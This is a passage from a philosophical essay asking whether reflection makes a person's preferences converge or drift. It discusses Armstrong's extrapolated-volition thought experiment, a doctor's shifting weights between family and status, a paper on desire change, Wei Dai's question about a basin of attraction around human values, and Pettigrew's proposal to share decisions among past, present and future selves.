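Even without new experiences, a person might reason her way to a view she would once have found appalling. In *Mahatma Armstrong*, Armstrong (2013) imagines a series of versions of himself under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. Each version approves of the next, but the first would be horrified by the last. The first wants to be more altruistic, and a later one extends his concern equally to all sentient creatures. Because no sharp line divides sentient creatures from other living things, the next version cares about everything alive. The line around life is also blurred, and by the seventh version he values objects as well as beings and dislikes the destruction of any of them.

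The steps in Armstrong's example are not very convincing. Readers objected that a blurred line doesn't make everything on both sides of it equal, and that a more intelligent version of the person should notice the mistake. Armstrong replied that the example was purely illustrative, but it still shows that approval need not carry over from one step to the next.

Suppose the doctor gives her family a weight of 0.80. At the start, she would refuse to become someone who gave them less than 0.60, but she will accept any argument that lowers the weight by 0.05, because such a small change always seems reasonable. After eight such arguments, each of which she approved by the values she held at the time, the weight is 0.40, and she may consider her old minimum of 0.60 sentimental.

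The obvious protection is to let the original doctor veto any step that she can foresee will take her below 0.60. One reader objected that a committed racist could then veto every change that would make him less racist. Another compared using the veto to children trying to avoid growing up because they have learned that adults care more about work than play. As a compromise, the first reader suggested allowing at most two or three steps between a person and her extrapolated self. With three steps, the doctor could not fall below 0.65. But the limit would also keep someone who started at 0.20 from rising above 0.35, even though she was right to give her family more weight.

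Another proposal is to let the first version argue with the last and accept the last version's values only if the first is persuaded. This seems fairer than a veto, because the first version may be wrong about where her values lead. A man in the eighteenth century might have rejected equal rights for black people because the same reasoning would give rights to women. He would have been right about that implication but wrong to reject the reasoning because of it. However, the last version may be much better at arguing, and someone has to decide which kinds of persuasion are legitimate, which the two versions may also disagree about.

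Some readers also thought reflective equilibrium was less likely to drift than Yudkowsky's method. When the doctor's wish to be more altruistic conflicts with her ordinary desires, she can moderate the wish instead of changing all the desires to fit it. This probably makes each revision smaller. But small revisions were enough to take her from 0.80 to 0.40, so reflective equilibrium would slow the drift without preventing it.

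### Which self should judge

To call a change in preferences drift rather than progress, we have to choose whose preferences to judge it by. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about well-being, considers whether a person should judge a change in her desires by the desires she had before it or those she has after it, and both answers create problems.

If a doctor judges changes in her desires by the desires she had before, almost every change looks like a mistake. A person who stops wanting something also stops trying to bring it about, so she is less likely to get it, which is bad by the standard of the desire she gave up. On this view, people should never have abandoned their childhood ambitions, and a doctor who expected reflection to change her desires would do best not to start reflecting.

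If an agent judges a change in her desires by the desires she will have afterward, she should acquire whichever ones are easiest to satisfy. Wanting to take up woodworking would be better than wanting to go to Mars, and wanting whatever will happen anyway would be best. The paper describes a machine that changes people's brains in this way. It leaves them content with everything, including the injustice around them, and they never try to change anything again. Their preferences have settled in a sense, but few people would see that as a reason to use the machine.

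A defender of reflection would say that the machine skips the steps that make a change reasonable. People should instead move gradually towards a coherent set of desires, each time starting from the desires they have. *The Desire Machine* raises three objections to this:

- Observation keeps people's beliefs in contact with the world as they revise them. Nothing obvious plays that part for desires, so coherence alone leaves too much open.
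- Some changes that we approve of are too large to count as a more coherent version of what came before. An adult's desires are not a tidied version of a five-year-old's. Coherence is also too easy to achieve, since someone with no desires at all has no conflicts.
- If satisfying desires is what makes a life go well, the people who used the machine are better off than the people who refused. Coherence could at most show that nobody ought to use it.

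The second objection is the most damaging to the convergence claim. Armstrong's seventh version developed through many small and reasonable steps, just as the child grew into the adult. If a defender argues that such steps justify the adult's values, they seem to justify the seventh version's values too.

The paper's answer is that desires can be more or less fitting, as fear is fitting when something is dangerous, and that satisfying an unfitting desire adds less to a person's well-being. What is fitting may differ from person to person. This would explain the problem with the machine and would let the doctor tell progress from drift, but the standard no longer comes from her own desires. With such a standard, she could criticise even a stable endpoint of her reflection, and the most fitting desires need not obey the axioms.

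### A broad basin

People who accept most of this evidence can still defend a weaker claim than convergence on a single fixed endpoint. They might hope, for example, that reflection leads people from a wide range of starting points to similar preferences. Small accidents would then not matter. The doctor might hear the arguments in a different order, or start from a different number, and still end up with nearly the same preferences.

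The software engineer Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether human values have such a basin, and how anyone could find out. He was responding to Paul Christiano's proposal that an AI system need only be roughly right about people's preferences if it lets them correct it. Dai observed that people may be wrong about their own values. They may also have habits that hinder correction, such as ignoring arguments against their moral beliefs or admiring people who never express doubt.

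One reader guessed that reflection could correct some large errors but not some small ones. The doctor could be badly mistaken about how often the village doctor is on call and soon recover, but a slight loss of interest in hearing objections might be permanent. The same reader thought that a careful enough process could remove mistakes faster than it introduced new ones. That may be true, but the argument for long reflection already depended on this premise, and the reader's version has no more evidence to support it.

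A wide basin also doesn't guarantee where a person near its edge will end up. Under the snowball rule, in which the stronger motive keeps growing, half of all starting weights lead to caring only about family and the other half to caring only about status. A doctor who starts at 0.5, the boundary between the two basins, can end up in either.

If reflection leads people from a very wide range of starting values to the same endpoint, it is unclear whose values that endpoint expresses. In the discussion of his thought experiment, Armstrong supposed that ten trillion moral starting points led to only a thousand endpoints, an average of ten billion starting points for each. He concluded that the process would determine the result more than anyone's initial values would. A reader replied that most problems have far fewer good solutions than places to start looking. Either could be right, depending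 on whether there is any reason to favor the thousand endpoints beyond the fact that people reach them.

Another of Dai's readers thought it would be astonishing if people and machines that influenced each other for generations could reach only one stable outcome. Some outcomes might look terrible to us. We might be wrong about that if our descendants understood more than we do, but we would be right if they had merely wired electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. The reader proposed treating people as damaged if they could no longer survive as hunter-gatherers. This test would exclude the people with electrodes, but also many sensible 80-year-olds, and it would not help us choose between a contented village doctor and a contented hospital doctor.

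### Keeping only what every endpoint shares

A more cautious defender can accept an incomplete ranking. On this view, the doctor prefers one job to another on reflection only if she would prefer it in every state she could end in or keep returning to.

A doctor choosing between three jobs might never settle on a ranking. Every winter she ranks the hospital first, the clinic second and the village third, and every summer she ranks the village first, the hospital second and the clinic third. She always prefers the hospital to the clinic, but she reverses the other two comparisons twice a year, so she has no reflective preference between the village and either of the others. She can therefore rule out the clinic as long as the hospital job is available, but she has to choose between the hospital and the village in some other way.

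This position doesn't require preferences to settle, and the preferences that all the rankings share can't form a circle, because no single ranking contains one. If each ranking also satisfies independence, so do the shared preferences. But they violate completeness, so the doctor still isn't a rational agent.

The shared part may also be very small. The doctor could break her original circle in three ways, which gave the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so no pair has the same order in all three. She can be sure that a preference is shared only if she knows every ranking her reflection could lead to. A path she hasn't thought of, such as a year abroad, could remove a preference from the shared part but could not add one.

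### Sharing the decision among past, present and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a way for people to choose even if their values never stop changing. In his account, which he developed in a book and describes in an essay for Open for Debate, a person should think of herself as a group of selves with different values. Her present self decides for the whole group until the next self takes over.

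Pettigrew argues that a person has to give some weight to the values of her future selves, because her decisions affect them. If her past selves made sacrifices that put her where she is, she may owe their values some weight too. Perhaps she can count her present values a bit more than theirs.

Suppose that the doctor's past self spent her twenties studying for a hospital career, that her present self leans towards the village, and that whichever job she takes, her future self will come to like it. Each self scores the jobs out of 10:

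| Job | Past self | Present self | The future self that the job would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| Village | 2 | 7 | 9 |

If she gives the three selves weights of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.35, the hospital scores 7.05 and the village 6.45. If she thinks she owes her past self less and uses weights of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, the village scores 7.3 and the hospital 6.6. Pettigrew acknowledges that a person's duties to her other selves allow a wide range of weights. The scores also have to mean the same thing for each self, which is doubtful when one of them does not exist yet.

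His proposal fits actual people better than the hope that their preferences will settle into a final ranking. It allows someone to adopt a child she doesn't now want, for the sake of the parent she would become, without deciding which of her selves is right. But it favors any option that makes people easy to please. The doctor's future self would give a 10 to a job that left her content with whatever happened, so the doctor would need some other reason to rate it lower.

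The proposal also doesn't guarantee consistency over time. Suppose the doctor weighs the values of all her selves and decides to work at the hospital for ten years, then move to the village. After ten years, a self who loves the hospital will be in charge, entitled to give her own values a bit more weight than those of her other selves. She may cancel the move by the same method her younger self used to plan it, without having learned anything new.
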